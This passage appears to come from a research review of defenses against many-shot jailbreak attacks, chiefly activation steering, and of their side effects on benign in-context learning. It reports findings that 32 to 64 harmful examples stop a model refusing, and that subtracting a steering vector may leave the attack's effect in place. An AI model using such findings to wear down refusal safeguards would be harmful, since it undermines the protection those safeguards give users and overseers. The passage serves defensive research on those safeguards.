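This is the most direct report of a defense damaging benign in-context learning, but it is qualitative. The appendix doesn't include scores, the name of the benign task or the size of the disturbance. Disturbing "normal in-context processing" might mean that the model learned less from examples, or that it could no longer follow the prompt at all. The finding is believable because the researchers had good reason to want the method to work, but it can't be compared with a measured loss such as 0.3 points on GSM8K.

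They then suspected that the model was treating the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they trained it with the vectors in place. They tried the original vectors, random vectors and vectors learned during training. None reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one preliminary exercise, the model learned perfectly to repeat only the tokens colored as the assistant's, but this didn't carry over at all to refusing many-shot attacks.

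*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) suggests one reason steering might not cleanly cancel an attack. It compared activations produced by many harmful examples with those produced by steering a model away from refusal. With 32 to 64 examples, the model stopped refusing, but its activations did not come to resemble the steered ones. If examples and steering produce the same behavior through different internal states, subtracting a vector may leave much of the examples' effect in place and add a new disturbance. This is compatible with the steady drift Chen and colleagues saw as harmful examples accumulated, because they plotted only two dimensions of the activations.

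Other work on steering reports smaller side effects, but measures them on standard benchmarks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested MMLU and TriviaQA and describes the scores as virtually unchanged, with the largest differences typically below 5%, although its results include differences of 8.5 and 12.3 points. It did not measure how scores on either benchmark changed as in-context examples were added, and its vectors weren't meant to stop many-shot attacks.

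*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used a better design. It crossed 29 steering strengths with 25 shot counts and found that steering and examples jointly determine what the model does. Running the same grid on both the attack and a harmless task would show whether any steering strength stops the attack while preserving benign in-context learning. The grid would have to cover several tasks, because the strength at which steering broke down differed between datasets.
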